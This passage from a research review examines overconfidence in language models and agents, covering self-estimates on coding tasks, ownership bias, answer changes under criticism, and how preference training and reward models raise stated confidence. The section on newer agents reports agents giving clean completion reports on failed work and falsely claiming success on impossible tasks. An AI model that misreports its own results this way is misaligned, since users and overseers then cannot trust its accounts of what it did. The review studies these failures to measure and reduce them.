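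Combining estimates from before and after the work had a similar limitation. Using the lower estimate reduced GPT's ECE from 0.42 to 0.32. Using the higher one gave GPT its best AUROC in the study, 0.68, but left it overconfident by 44 points.

Asking several models for a second opinion wouldn't have solved the problem either. Before the work, all three predicted the same outcome for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were correct. With the bug-finding prompt, they agreed on 44% of the tasks, and 38% of those predictions were correct.

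### Estimates from the agent doing the work

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked agents to estimate their own success. They began with single-step tasks, asking Llama, GPT and Claude models to predict whether they could solve each of 1,140 short Python problems. Every model was overconfident, even though the prompt warned that failing after a confident prediction would have very serious consequences. Most models did better than chance at distinguishing the problems they would solve from those they wouldn't. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and tended to make this distinction better, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

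The researchers turned off reasoning for this experiment because a model could otherwise have solved the problem in its hidden reasoning before making its prediction.

The multi-step experiment used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, another collection of real software problems. Ten model configurations, five from OpenAI and five from Anthropic, could make up to 70 tool calls per task. The agent estimated its chance of eventually succeeding after every call, then gave a final estimate after submitting its solution, without being told whether the solution had worked.

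All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked through a task, including Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning turned on. Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as the agents became familiar with the task. GPT-4o was the only model whose overconfidence fell substantially, and it was also the weakest at the tasks. The reasoning models' estimates were no better than those of the other models, and sometimes worse.

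The Sonnet models' AUROC rose during the early steps and then fell below its starting value. The models quickly became confident on tasks they went on to solve, which at first helped separate these from the others. Later, their confidence also gradually rose on tasks they would fail. For several of the models, AUROC recovered when they were asked to reflect on the submitted solution.

Final estimates distinguished successes from failures significantly better than first estimates in four of the ten configurations: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 without reasoning. This is some evidence against the idea that seeing finished work makes an agent's judgment worse. However, the agents gave their first estimate after one tool call, so this isn't strictly a before-and-after comparison.

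The Sonnet models grew more confident as they worked, whereas Kaddour and colleagues found growing doubt. In their study, a fresh copy of the model read another agent's unfinished work and looked for signs of trouble. In this one, the agent estimated its success while doing its own work, with all its earlier estimates still in the conversation. The tasks and most of the models also differed. Nobody has varied only the estimator's role, so the cause of the contrast is unknown.

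### Learning from lost contracts

An agent can see its own work without learning whether it succeeded. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave models this feedback while offering each one nine programming contracts in a row. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. An accepted contract earned $1 if the code was correct and cost $1 if it was not, and the model learned the result before the next offer. Declining earned nothing and gave no feedback.

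For most of the models, the researchers used 271 problems that all of them could solve and 193 that none could. They formed all 512 possible nine-contract sequences of solvable and unsolvable problems, so half the contracts were winnable. A model that accepted every contract would break even on average. A model that judged perfectly would accept only the winnable half and earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

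The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 lowered their estimates of success after seeing their failures, and their profits rose considerably. By the fifth contract, Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the offers. GPT-4.1's estimates hardly changed, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models. Every model still overestimated its chances after nine contracts.

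Sonnet 3.5 earned more because it became choosier about contracts. It could tell solvable problems from unsolvable ones to some extent from the beginning, and this ability did not improve. The instructions also helped by explaining that a failed contract was a sign of overconfidence and that the models should be more careful in future. The experiment therefore shows that some models can act on a failure when told what it means, but not that they would draw the lesson themselves.

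The Sonnet models reacted to explicit failures in one experiment and became more overconfident without such feedback in the other. An error message during a long task is weaker evidence than a lost contract, because the agent can fix the error and still not know whether the whole solution works.

### A sensible bet on a wrong estimate

The models' decisions were mostly reasonable given their own estimates. Suppose a model puts its chance of completing a contract at 80%, and it earns $1 if it succeeds and loses $1 if it fails. Its expected profit is 0.80 × $1 − 0.20 × $1 = $0.60, so it accepts. If its true chance is only 40%, its overestimate has led it to accept a contract that loses $0.20 on average.

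Suppose the model accepts a contract only if it estimates at least a 70% chance of success. After a few failures, its estimate for similar contracts falls from 80% to 65%, so it starts to decline them. It is still overconfident by 25 points, but it has stopped losing money. In the experiment, too, acceptance rates fell much more than estimates did.

Barkan and colleagues tested whether each model had such a cutoff, allowing it to depend on how much money the model had made so far. A cutoff correctly predicted nearly all decisions, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that accepted every contract would also pass. The models also had to write their estimate right before their decision, so the agreement may partly reflect consistency within one short reply.

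The researchers then worked out how much each model seemed to value money. If *u*(*w*) is the value of having *w* dollars and *p* is the cutoff, a model at its cutoff is indifferent between accepting and declining:

*p* × [*u*(*w* + 1) − *u*(*w*)] = (1 − *p*) × [*u*(*w*) − *u*(*w* − 1)]

With a cutoff of 70%, losing a dollar matters 0.70 / 0.30, or about 2.3, times as much as gaining one. This calculation makes *u* rise with wealth for any cutoff between 0% and 100%, because both sides of the equation must have the same sign. Barkan and colleagues count the fact that *u* always rose as further evidence of rationality, but the only evidence for rational decisions is that the cutoffs were consistent.

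The cutoffs imply that all the models were risk-averse. Alternatively, the models may have discounted their own estimates, especially since the prompt warned them about overconfidence. A model that writes 70% but treats it as 50% would make the same choices as a risk-averse one.

### Newer agents and false reports of success

Later tests in 2026 found overconfidence in newer agents too, with exceptions. In a preliminary experiment, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko had agents rebuild programs from scratch and estimate their score on hidden tests, from 0 to 100. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by about 20 points on average, and their estimates were only weakly related to their actual scores.

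In a second experiment, the researchers asked the agents to estimate their scores only after they had finished. GPT-5.6 Sol consistently overestimated its score and sometimes gave itself about 95 for work that scored below 50. Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its score, typically by more than 10 points. The hard-easy effect may explain part of this, since Opus 5 averaged 96.8% on these tasks and had almost no room to overestimate. On one very difficult program, Opus 5 and Sol both gave themselves about 70%, but their true scores were 7% and 14.5%.

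Other studies used the agents' final reports instead of asking for a number. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), coding agents worked through tasks in several stages. They gave a clean report, saying the work was complete and mentioning no problem, in 52% of failed stages and 73% of successful ones. If a clean report counts as high confidence and any other report as low, the AUROC is (0.73 + 0.48) / 2, or about 0.61. Stages with a clean report failed 57% of the time, compared with 65% of all stages.

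Agents rarely failed because they ran out of time. For six of the models, the typical failed stage ended with 77 to 93 minutes unused. Agents usually stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed, so a requirement they had overlooked was likely to be missing from both the code and their checks. *CURA* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer, and in 64 of 71 failed attempts the agent ended by claiming the task was complete.

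### Research tasks on which the final estimate helps

Final estimates can separate success from failure much better than these results suggest. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on difficult research questions, with tools for searching the web and reading pages. The agents rated their confidence at every step, and the average AUROC of these ratings rose from 0.60 halfway through to 0.85 at the end.

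The researchers attribute the late improvement to agents changing direction. An agent might search for headmasters who became ambassadors, give up, and start again from a list of Nobel laureates. Its confidence during the first search then does little to predict whether its final answer is right. On one set of questions, agents changed direction at least once in 87% of attempts. Confidence ratings became more closely related to success after the last change.

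The agents were still very overconfident. Their confidence averaged 77% halfway through and 65% at the end, but only 31% of the attempts succeeded. The ECE at the end was 0.34, which equals the gap between average confidence and the success rate, so the overconfidence wasn't limited to a few high ratings. Search tools may contribute, since *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that web search and similar tools systematically made agents overconfident.

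Models can sometimes discriminate well between success and failure on coding tasks, it seems. On a set of command-line tasks, Li and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.87 at the end for three models, compared with 0.51 to 0.58 for the ordinary patch reviewers. These agents had seen the output of their own commands, whereas the reviewers had only a patch and couldn't run it. Access to the record of the run may therefore explain the difference. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) provides some support for this, because a simple statistical model trained on signals from the whole record predicted success better than several standard methods.

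But access to the record isn't always enough. The Sonnet models had it too and still became more overconfident. An agent can also get a high AUROC just by recognizing hard tasks. Hathidara trained a small agent to predict its success and found that recognizing the tasks it would fail was easier for it to learn than telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

### What overconfident decisions cost

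Ratings that are too high can still help agents decide when to try again. In a test by Li and colleagues, agents that restarted a research task whenever their final confidence was below 90% got more answers right than agents that paused to reconsider during the task, using a similar number of steps. The 90% cutoff flagged 76% of all failed attempts, and 88% of the attempts it flagged had failed. A 50% cutoff would have missed many failures because the agents' ratings were so high.

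Overconfidence wastes more computation when the task can't be done at all. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) gave agents tasks that required a tool they didn't have. Continuing until the attempt failed used 2.3 to 5 times as many tokens as stopping early, depending on the model. *CURA* added a check to identify impossible tasks in advance. It caught 20 of 27 and didn't reject any feasible task. The seven it missed cost 2.8 times as much as an average task, and the agent falsely claimed success on each.

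An agent's wrong judgment of its results can also misdirect its later work. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examined agents that ran series of machine-learning experiments, using earlier results to choose each new one. In one task, the agents tried to make a model train faster. Repeating the same experiment changed the result more than most of their modifications did, but the agents often mistook a lucky run for an improvement. Of 324 follow-up experiments, 194 built on an improvement that wasn't real.

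## Experiments that change who appears to have written the answer

Chat systems label each turn of a conversation as the user's or the assistant's, and the model's replies normally go in the assistant's turns. Researchers who control the whole text can put the same answer in either the user's or the assistant's turn before asking the model to rate its confidence in it. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared the two placements in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* and found that models were more confident in an answer when it appeared in the assistant's turn. They call this ownership bias.

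### The same answer in two places

The main experiment used MMLU, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. In the assistant version of the prompt, the user asks a question, the assistant's turn contains the letter of one option, and the user then asks how confident the model is in that answer. In the user version, a single user message introduces a question "with answer", gives the options and the same letter, and asks how confident the model is.

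The researchers measured confidence in three ways. With P(True), they asked the model whether the answer was correct and recorded the probability it assigned to "true". With the percentage method, they asked for a rating from 0% to 100%. With the word scale, they offered seven labels from "very low" to "very high" and converted them to evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1. For percentages and words, they calculated the probability of each permitted reply, corrected for models' tendency to favor some replies whatever the question, and used the most probable one.

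This table shows how many percentage points higher the average confidence was in the assistant's turn.

| Model | P(True) | Percentage | Word scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.4 | 8.1 | 23.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 16.4 | 19.5 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 7.0 | 35.4 | 46.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.2 | 12.1 | 27.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 15.8 | 32.1 | 19.8 |
| Average | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |

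All 18 differences are statistically significant, but their size depends heavily on the model and the method. The larger Llama's percentage ratings hardly changed, while those of Qwen3 30B rose by 35 points. Model size doesn't explain this variation. The larger Llama showed less bias than the smaller one on every measure, but the larger Qwen3 and Gemma models showed more bias than the smaller ones when they gave percentages.

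The researchers repeated the experiment on school mathematics (GSM8K), on questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and on MMLU questions without the answer options. They also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on ordinary MMLU questions.

| Test | P(True) | Percentage | Word scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, six open models | 19.5 | 10.1 | 13.5 |
| TruthfulQA, six open models | 9.4 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
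| MMLU without options, six open models | 7.5 | 16.5 | 19.6 |
| MMLU with options, GPT-5.2 | 7.6 | 11.2 | 22.2 |

Average confidence was always higher for answers placed in the assistant's turn, but some of the increases were near zero. On GSM8K, confidence rose by only 1 to 9 points for Qwen3 30B and by 2 to 3 points for Gemma 3 27B.

### Four options that add up to more than 100%

Only one of the four options on an MMLU question is right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for confidence in each option in a separate prompt and added up the ratings. Depending on the method, the totals averaged roughly 198 to 315% when the answers were in the assistant's turn and 135 to 243% when they were in the user's turn.

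This check can reveal overconfidence without an answer key. Even a model that has no information about a question can pass it by giving each option 25%. Dividing the totals by four gives an average confidence per option of about 50 to 79% when the answer was in the assistant's turn and 34 to 61% when it was in the user's turn. Exactly 25% of the options were right, so the models were overconfident in both cases, but less so in the user's turn.

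The models couldn't see their ratings of the other options, so they couldn't notice that the ratings summed to more than 100%. But every prompt listed all four options, and a model that considered the alternatives would rarely have found two or three of them likely. Some of the excess may come from a general tendency to agree that a proposed answer is right, which would raise the totals in both versions.

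### Does a model trust an answer because it produced it?

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues think the model assumes that it would have given a different answer if it hadn't been confident in this one. They contrast this with sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users. If sycophancy had been the main influence, the models would have been more confident in the user's answers than in their own, but they were less confident.

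However, the user in these prompts only presents an answer and asks about it, without claiming to have worked it out or to believe it. This leaves the model little to defer to. A stronger test would have the user say that they are sure of the answer.

The multiple-choice experiment raises a bigger problem for the idea that the models trusted answers because they had produced them. The researchers put each of the four options into the assistant's turn, one at a time, so three of every four "own" answers were ones the model would not have chosen.

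A model could have a sensible reason to trust an answer that researchers falsely attribute to it. Suppose it usually gets 73% of such questions right and has no other information about this one. If the conversation shows that it chose B, it should be about 73% confident in B, even though the researchers actually made that choice. Some of the models' apparent bias toward their own answers may come from this kind of inference.

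The two prompts also differed in ways that might have affected confidence. In the percentage and word-scale versions, the question was about "your answer" when the answer was in the assistant's turn and "the answer" when it was in the user's. One prompt had several turns and the other only one.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested wording and position separately in ten models. Whether the prompt said that the model had written a piece of code, said that another model had, or didn't mention the author, the model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. Ratings changed much more when the code appeared in the model's own earlier turn. This makes it less likely that the words "your answer" caused most of the ownership bias.

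The researchers also found that the effect was strongest when a model rated code it had actually just written, and often weak or absent when they had put someone else's code in its turn. In a multiple-choice test, models rated every option, chose one and then rated them all again, favoring the one they had chosen. The researchers also selected some options for the model, to check whether the rating of any option presented as its choice would rise as much.

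These results suggest that the forced options in the MMLU experiment may have diluted the bias, since an average over four options could combine a large increase in confidence for the model's real choice with smaller increases for the other three. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues split their results by whether the answer was right, not by whether the model would have chosen it. Still, some wrong answers that received near-zero confidence in the user's turn received up to 60% in the assistant's. Most of the models chose the right option on at least two thirds of the questions, so many of these wrong answers can't have been their choice, and position alone must have some effect.

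### Hiding a model's first answer from it

Researchers can't easily make a person forget an answer, but they can make a language model forget one by removing it from the text the model is given, which is the model's only memory of it. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) used this to study how models reconsider a choice.

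The researchers' main model, Gemma 3 12B, chose which of two latitudes belonged to a city, then answered the same question again. Its first choice was either visible in its own turn or replaced with "xx". The second prompt could also include invented advice attributed to another model. The researchers calculated confidence from the token probabilities of the two options, adjusted to match Gemma's accuracy.

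Gemma changed 13.1% of its answers when it could see them and 32.5% when it couldn't. Without advice, it never changed a visible answer, but it changed about 12% of hidden ones (implied by the reported averages). Seeing the answer raised Gemma's confidence in it by about 21 points, although the answer contained no new information about the city. With the answer hidden and no advice, Gemma's confidence was almost exactly what it should have been.

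Copying can't fully explain this. In a simpler task, the model had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers replaced its first answer with the wrong one. The model corrected 74.5% of these wrong answers but changed only 8.8% of its own, so it still used the question even when it could see an answer.

The best evidence that ownership matters comes from a version in which the researchers told Gemma that the visible answer was another model's. Gemma then changed 33.2% of visible answers and 31.3% of hidden ones, a difference that chance could easily explain, so showing the answer no longer had a detectable effect.

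This seems to conflict with the finding that a statement about authorship hardly affects ratings, but Khullar and colleagues varied those statements only for code outside the model's own turns. Such a statement may be able to cancel ownership bias but not create it. Testing both statements in both positions could show whether this is right.

A model that fails to correct an answer isn't necessarily confident in it, though. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) put identical errors, some as simple as 1 + 1 = 3, in either the user's turn or the assistant's turn and measured how often models still reached the right answer. The "blind spot" is the relative drop in success when the error is in the assistant's turn instead of the user's. If a model succeeds 80% of the time with the error in the user's turn and 28% with it in the assistant's, its blind spot is 1 − 0.28 / 0.80, or 65%. The average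 across 14 open models was 64.5%.

In the assistant version, the model continued a reply that already contained the error, and often it stopped there. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, even though the error was still in the assistant's turn. The models may have left many errors uncorrected because nothing prompted them to check, not because they were confident. Tsui claims only an effect of conversational role, since the design can't separate the effect of a turn's label from the effects of its position or authorship.

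### Moving the answer to the user's turn

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose using ownership bias to get better confidence ratings. After the model answers, a developer can copy the answer into a new user message and ask for the rating there. This requires no further training and only one extra prompt. The table shows the average effect on MMLU for the six open models.

| Method | ECE, assistant's turn | ECE, user's turn | Brier, assistant's turn | Brier, user's turn |
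|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Percentage | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Word scale | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.18 |

These are large improvements, but the ratings were still poor. Rating every option 25% would have given an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.1875. Only the word scale in the user's turn had a better average Brier score, and only slightly. That average depends on the two Qwen3 models, whose scores of about 0.06 look surprisingly good for models that missed 17 to 27% of the questions when answering directly. Without them, the average is 0.24. With P(True), the remedy also left ECE about twice as high as in the corresponding base models.

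The benefit varied by model. For Llama 3.1 70B, P(True) in the user's turn cut ECE from 0.113 to 0.022. For Qwen3 4B, it lowered average confidence by 16 points but left ECE at 0.21. Qwen3 4B's average rating in the user's turn was at most about 5 points too high, so much of the remaining error must have come from ratings that were too high for some options and too low for others.

Testing the remedy on forced options also makes lower confidence look more useful than it might be in practice, because only a quarter of those answers were right. Suppose a model gets 73% of its real answers right and is 85% confident in them. If putting the answers in the user's turn lowers its confidence by 27 points, to 58%, the model goes from 12 points overconfident to 15 points underconfident. The tests without options are a better guide because each prompt contained one answer instead of four competing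 ones. In the mathematics and open-ended MMLU tests, putting the answer in the user's turn still lowered average ECE by 0.06 to 0.18, depending on the test and method.

A user who wants to know which answers to check also needs ratings that discriminate better between correct and incorrect answers. Khullar and colleagues report that GPT-5's ratings of its own code had an AUROC of 0.99 when the code was in a user's turn, 0.92 when it was in an earlier assistant's turn, and 0.89 when GPT-5 wrote and rated the code in the same reply. Ratings of code that failed its tests rose more than ratings of code that passed. Claude Sonnet 4's ratings of the same GPT-5 code had an AUROC of 0.99 even when the code was in the assistant's turn.

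This gain is encouraging, but it may be very different on other coding tasks, because ordinary reviews of patches did little better than guessing in the study by Kaddour and colleagues. Tsui also tested real errors that models had made and left uncorrected. When these appeared in the user's turn, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8% of them. Moving an answer to the user's turn can make a model less confident in it, but usually won't make the model find its own mistake.

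Ownership bias could help explain why ChatGPT and Gemini claimed higher totals after answering in some of the Carnegie Mellon studies, since the chat by then contained many more of their own answers. Nobody has tested this by moving all the answers to the user's turn and asking for a total again. The bias can't explain all overconfidence after answering, because Kaddour's reviewers were still very overconfident about patches they hadn't written in the same conversation. Kale's final prompt told models that they had already answered, yet most of their ratings improved.

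### Asking a model to think again

If a model is as sure as it claims, it should keep its answer when asked to reconsider. Pawitan and Holmes (2025), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, tested this with three models from 2024. The questions included 187 on causal judgment, 250 on whether an argument was logically valid, and 46 statistical puzzles. After each answer, whether right or wrong, the researchers asked the model to think again carefully.

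| Task | Model | Accuracy at first | Accuracy after rethinking | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal judgment | GPT-4o | 67% | 66% | 13% | 23% |
| | GPT-4-turbo | 70% | 60% | 51% | 86% |
| | Mistral Large 2 | 68% | 45% | 80% | 100% |
| Logical validity | GPT-4o | 62% | 66% | 12% | 30% |
| | GPT-4-turbo | 66% | 45% | 83% | 98% |
| | Mistral Large 2 | 68% | 33% | 98% | 99% |
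| Statistical puzzles | GPT-4o | 52% | 54% | 8% | 18% |
| | GPT-4-turbo | 57% | 46% | 54% | 80% |
| | Mistral Large 2 | 61% | 54% | 29% | 44% |

GPT-4o mostly kept its answers, and its accuracy barely changed. The other two models often changed theirs and became less accurate on all three tasks. On logical validity, Mistral reversed nearly every answer, and its accuracy fell from 68% to 33%, close to the 32% it would have scored by reversing all of them.

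The models did change wrong answers more often than right ones, but that isn't enough to improve accuracy. The first two tasks had only two possible answers, so changing a wrong answer always made it right. If a share *a* of the first answers is right, and the model changes a share *r* of the right answers and *w* of the wrong ones, its accuracy rises only if

(1 − *a*) × *w* > *a* × *r*

A model that starts with two thirds of its answers right must change wrong answers at more than twice the rate of right ones to improve its accuracy. On causal judgment, GPT-4-turbo started with 70% right and changed wrong answers at only 1.7 times the rate of right ones, so it lost more right answers than it gained.

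Whether the model kept its answer still helped indicate whether it was right. On causal judgment, GPT-4-turbo was right 89% of the time when it kept its answer and 42% when it changed it. A user could trust an answer more if the model kept it after the request, but shouldn't simply accept a changed answer.

On questions about logical validity, GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo gave every answer a confidence score of 100, although about a third were wrong. Mistral gave 100 to 79% of its answers and 95 to the rest. In a separate session, GPT-4-turbo changed 88% of its answers to these questions when asked to think again. Pawitan and Holmes conclude that the models had no internally coherent sense of confidence.

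However, the request itself may suggest that the answer was wrong. The researchers tested this on causal judgment with a more neutral prompt, which explained that they always ask models to double-check. They also used this prompt after asking for a confidence score. The table gives the share of answers each model changed.

| Model | Simple request | Neutral request | Neutral request after a confidence score |
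|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17% | 4% | 2% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 61% | 50% | 33% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 87% | 71% | 1% |

In the most striking result, Mistral changed 71% of its answers after the neutral request, but only 1% if it had first given a confidence score. The question and the request were the same, so the high score in the conversation seems to have made it keep its answer. This is relevant to the Carnegie Mellon studies, in which earlier ratings also stayed in view.

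More reasoning before the first answer had a similar effect on some models. When the researchers had the models plan their reasoning in several steps, GPT-4-turbo changed 20% of its causal judgments instead of 61%, and its accuracy rose from 71% to 76% after rethinking. Mistral's accuracy still fell, from 72% to 52%. OpenAI's models also differed in how often they changed their answers about logical validity. The original GPT-4 changed 83% of them, while GPT-4o changed 18%.

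### How opposing advice outweighs a first choice

A model can be very sensitive to a suggestion that it is wrong when it cannot see its first answer. Kumaran and colleagues gave Gemma advice that agreed or disagreed with its first choice, along with the adviser's supposed accuracy. When the advice disagreed, Gemma changed its answer 39.2% of the time if its first choice was visible and 85.0% of the time if it was hidden.

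The researchers compared these changes with Bayes' rule, which specifies how much new evidence should alter a probability. Suppose a model is 75% confident in A, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time recommends B. The model's new confidence in A should be

(0.75 × 0.30) / (0.75 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.70) = 0.56

Under Bayes' rule, Gemma should lose about 19 points of confidence in A but keep that answer. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma responded to opposing advice 2.58 times as strongly, on average, as Bayes' rule allows. In this example, a response that large would reduce its confidence in A to about 27%, so it would switch to B. It gave supporting advice almost the right weight, 1.10 times the Bayesian amount.

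Even when Gemma could see its answer, it gave opposing advice about twice the proper weight, after the researchers adjusted for the confidence it gained from seeing the answer. Overweighting the advice lowered its confidence and seeing the answer raised it, so the two biases partly cancelled out. After opposing advice, Gemma was overconfident by 9 points when its answer was visible, compared with underconfident by 30 points when it was hidden.

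This helps explain how the same kind of model can stick to its answer in one chat and abandon it immediately in another. A visible answer keeps its advantage until something suggests that it is wrong, and even a polite request to think again may be enough. Gemma was still less likely to abandon choices that it had initially been more confident in.

Simple sycophancy doesn't explain these results well. A model that tended to agree with its adviser should also give too much weight to supporting advice, and that tendency wouldn't explain ownership bias. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may still make models too ready to accept criticism, but they did not compare models with and without that training.

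## Training effects and confidence signals inside the model

Overconfidence may begin when developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. They take a base model, trained to predict text, and train it further on example answers and on people's preferences between answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six models before and after this further training, called instruction tuning. It raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points on average, and the chat format added another 2.7.

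### Base models and their assistant versions

The researchers gave each base model MMLU questions as plain text. They gave the instruction-tuned version the same questions twice, first as plain text and then in a chat format. They measured confidence as the token probability of the answer letters. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE).

| Model | Base model | Instruction-tuned, plain text | Instruction-tuned, chat format |
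|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Average | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

Instruction tuning and the chat format both made every model worse, but by very different amounts. Gemma 3 4B alone accounts for about 40% of the average increase from instruction tuning. For Llama 3.1 70B, the chat format did slightly more harm than the tuning.

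Llama 3.1 8B had an accuracy of 62.8% as a base model, 68.8% after instruction tuning and 69.1% in the chat format. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was its accuracy plus its ECE, or about 69%, 81% and 86%. On that assumption, instruction tuning raised accuracy by 6 points and confidence by about 11, and the chat format raised confidence by about another 5 points with almost no gain in accuracy.

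This calculation assumes that the ECE covers only the answer the model chose. The paper describes scoring all four options, but its Brier scores don't fit this. Gemma 3 4B got 58% of the questions right in the chat format, so its Brier score over all four options couldn't be above about 0.35. The paper gives 0.416, which fits a score for the chosen answer alone.

Base models are usually well calibrated because their training penalizes probabilities that are too high or too low. The penalty for each piece of text is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Suppose a certain word comes next 60% of the time, but the model gives it a probability of 90%. With natural logarithms, the average penalty is −0.6 ln 0.9 − 0.4 ln 0.1, or 0.98. If the model gave the word 60%, the penalty would be 0.67. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) generalizes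 this argument: if scaling a group of probabilities up or down would reduce the penalty, training hasn't minimized it. Later training has other goals and can undo this calibration. The paper reprints OpenAI's plots showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

The argument applies to the probabilities a model assigns to pieces of text, not to a percentage it writes when asked how sure it is. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues repeated their comparison with P(True) and stated confidence, asking about each of the four options in turn. These are the average ECEs for the six models.

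| Method | Base model | Instruction-tuned, plain text | Instruction-tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Percentage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Word scale | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The researchers conclude that training after the base stage is the root cause of poor calibration. That fits the results for P(True), but about two thirds of the error in stated confidence was already present in the base models. Some of that error comes from the test, in which three of every four answers were wrong. Base models also haven't been trained to respond to requests for a confidence rating, so their ratings may mostly imitate how people write about confidence.

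### Reward models that prefer high ratings

Instruction tuning combines several kinds of training, and the comparison can't show which of them makes confidence judgments worse. One possible cause is the reward model, a separate model that developers train to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Developers then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If expressing high confidence raises the score, the language model will learn to do it.

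Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found that reward models favor answers with high confidence ratings. They made two copies of the same answer and added a random rating to each, from 7 to 10 on one and from 0 to 3 on the other. The reward models consistently gave a higher score to the copy with the high rating, even when people had rejected the answer. When the researchers gave the better of two answers a low rating and the worse one a high rating, the reward models gave the worse answer a higher score much more often than they did without ratings.

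They then tested whether this bias makes language models overconfident. They retrained the reward model to favor high confidence ratings on answers people had preferred and low ones on answers people had rejected. They trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on the same 20,480 prompts with either the original or the retrained reward model. A quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for a confidence rating. They also trained a version with the original reward model and no such requests.

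The table shows Llama's averages on six tests when it answered directly, without written reasoning. Average confidence is again accuracy plus ECE, so it is an upper estimate.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Average confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 51% | 0.43 | 94% | 0.55 |
| Original reward model, no rating requests | 54% | 0.41 | 95% | 0.55 |
| Original reward model, with rating requests | 54% | 0.46 | 100% | 0.51 |
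| Retrained reward model, with rating requests | 54% | 0.37 | 92% | 0.56 |

The last two rows differ only in the reward model. Llama learned to give nearly every answer the top rating when trained with the original one. Both Llama and Mistral had lower ECE on all six tests with the retrained one. This is good evidence that a biased reward model can make a language model state higher confidence.

The bias explains little of Llama's overconfidence, though. Before any preference training, Llama's average confidence was already about 94%, while its accuracy was 51%. Retraining the reward model lowered average confidence only to 92%. For Llama's direct answers, ECE fell on four of the six tests after ordinary preference training, and average accuracy rose more than average confidence, although Leng and colleagues write that this training worsened calibration.

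The retrained reward model also did little to help users find wrong answers. Llama's AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.56, but Mistral's fell from 0.54 to 0.52. The correction had no obvious downside in conversation. On MT-Bench, which scores multi-turn chats out of 10, Llama scored 8.05 with the retrained reward model and 8.00 after ordinary training.

The researchers' other method keeps the original reward model but removes the confidence rating before scoring the answer. It then adjusts the score *r* according to the rating *s*, which runs from 0 to 1, and the running average of recent scores, *m*:

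adjusted score = *r* + 2 × (*r* − *m*) × (*s* − 0.5)

A rating of 90% adds 0.8 points if the answer scores one point above average and subtracts 0.8 points if it scores one point below. With this method, average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.33 for Llama and 0.35 for Mistral, compared with 0.46 and 0.41 after training with the original reward model and rating requests.

But unlike the Brier score, the formula isn't a proper scoring rule. The adjustment changes linearly with the rating, so the best rating is always 100% if the answer's expected score is above average and 0% if it is below. The method can therefore teach a model to rate good answers higher than bad ones, but it gives the model no incentive to state 70% when its chance of being right is 70%.

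### Too much probability on one answer

Preference training may also distort token probabilities. If 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B, a model that matched their preferences would choose A over B 70% of the time, but preference training often pushes that share much higher. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) call this preference collapse in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*. They argue that it carries over to multiple-choice questions, so the model puts too much probability on one letter whether or not the answer is right.

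To remedy this, they took four preference-trained models and trained each further on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with known answers, drawn from three sets. They then tested the models on 2,000 other questions from the same sets and 2,000 from ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions that the training didn't include.

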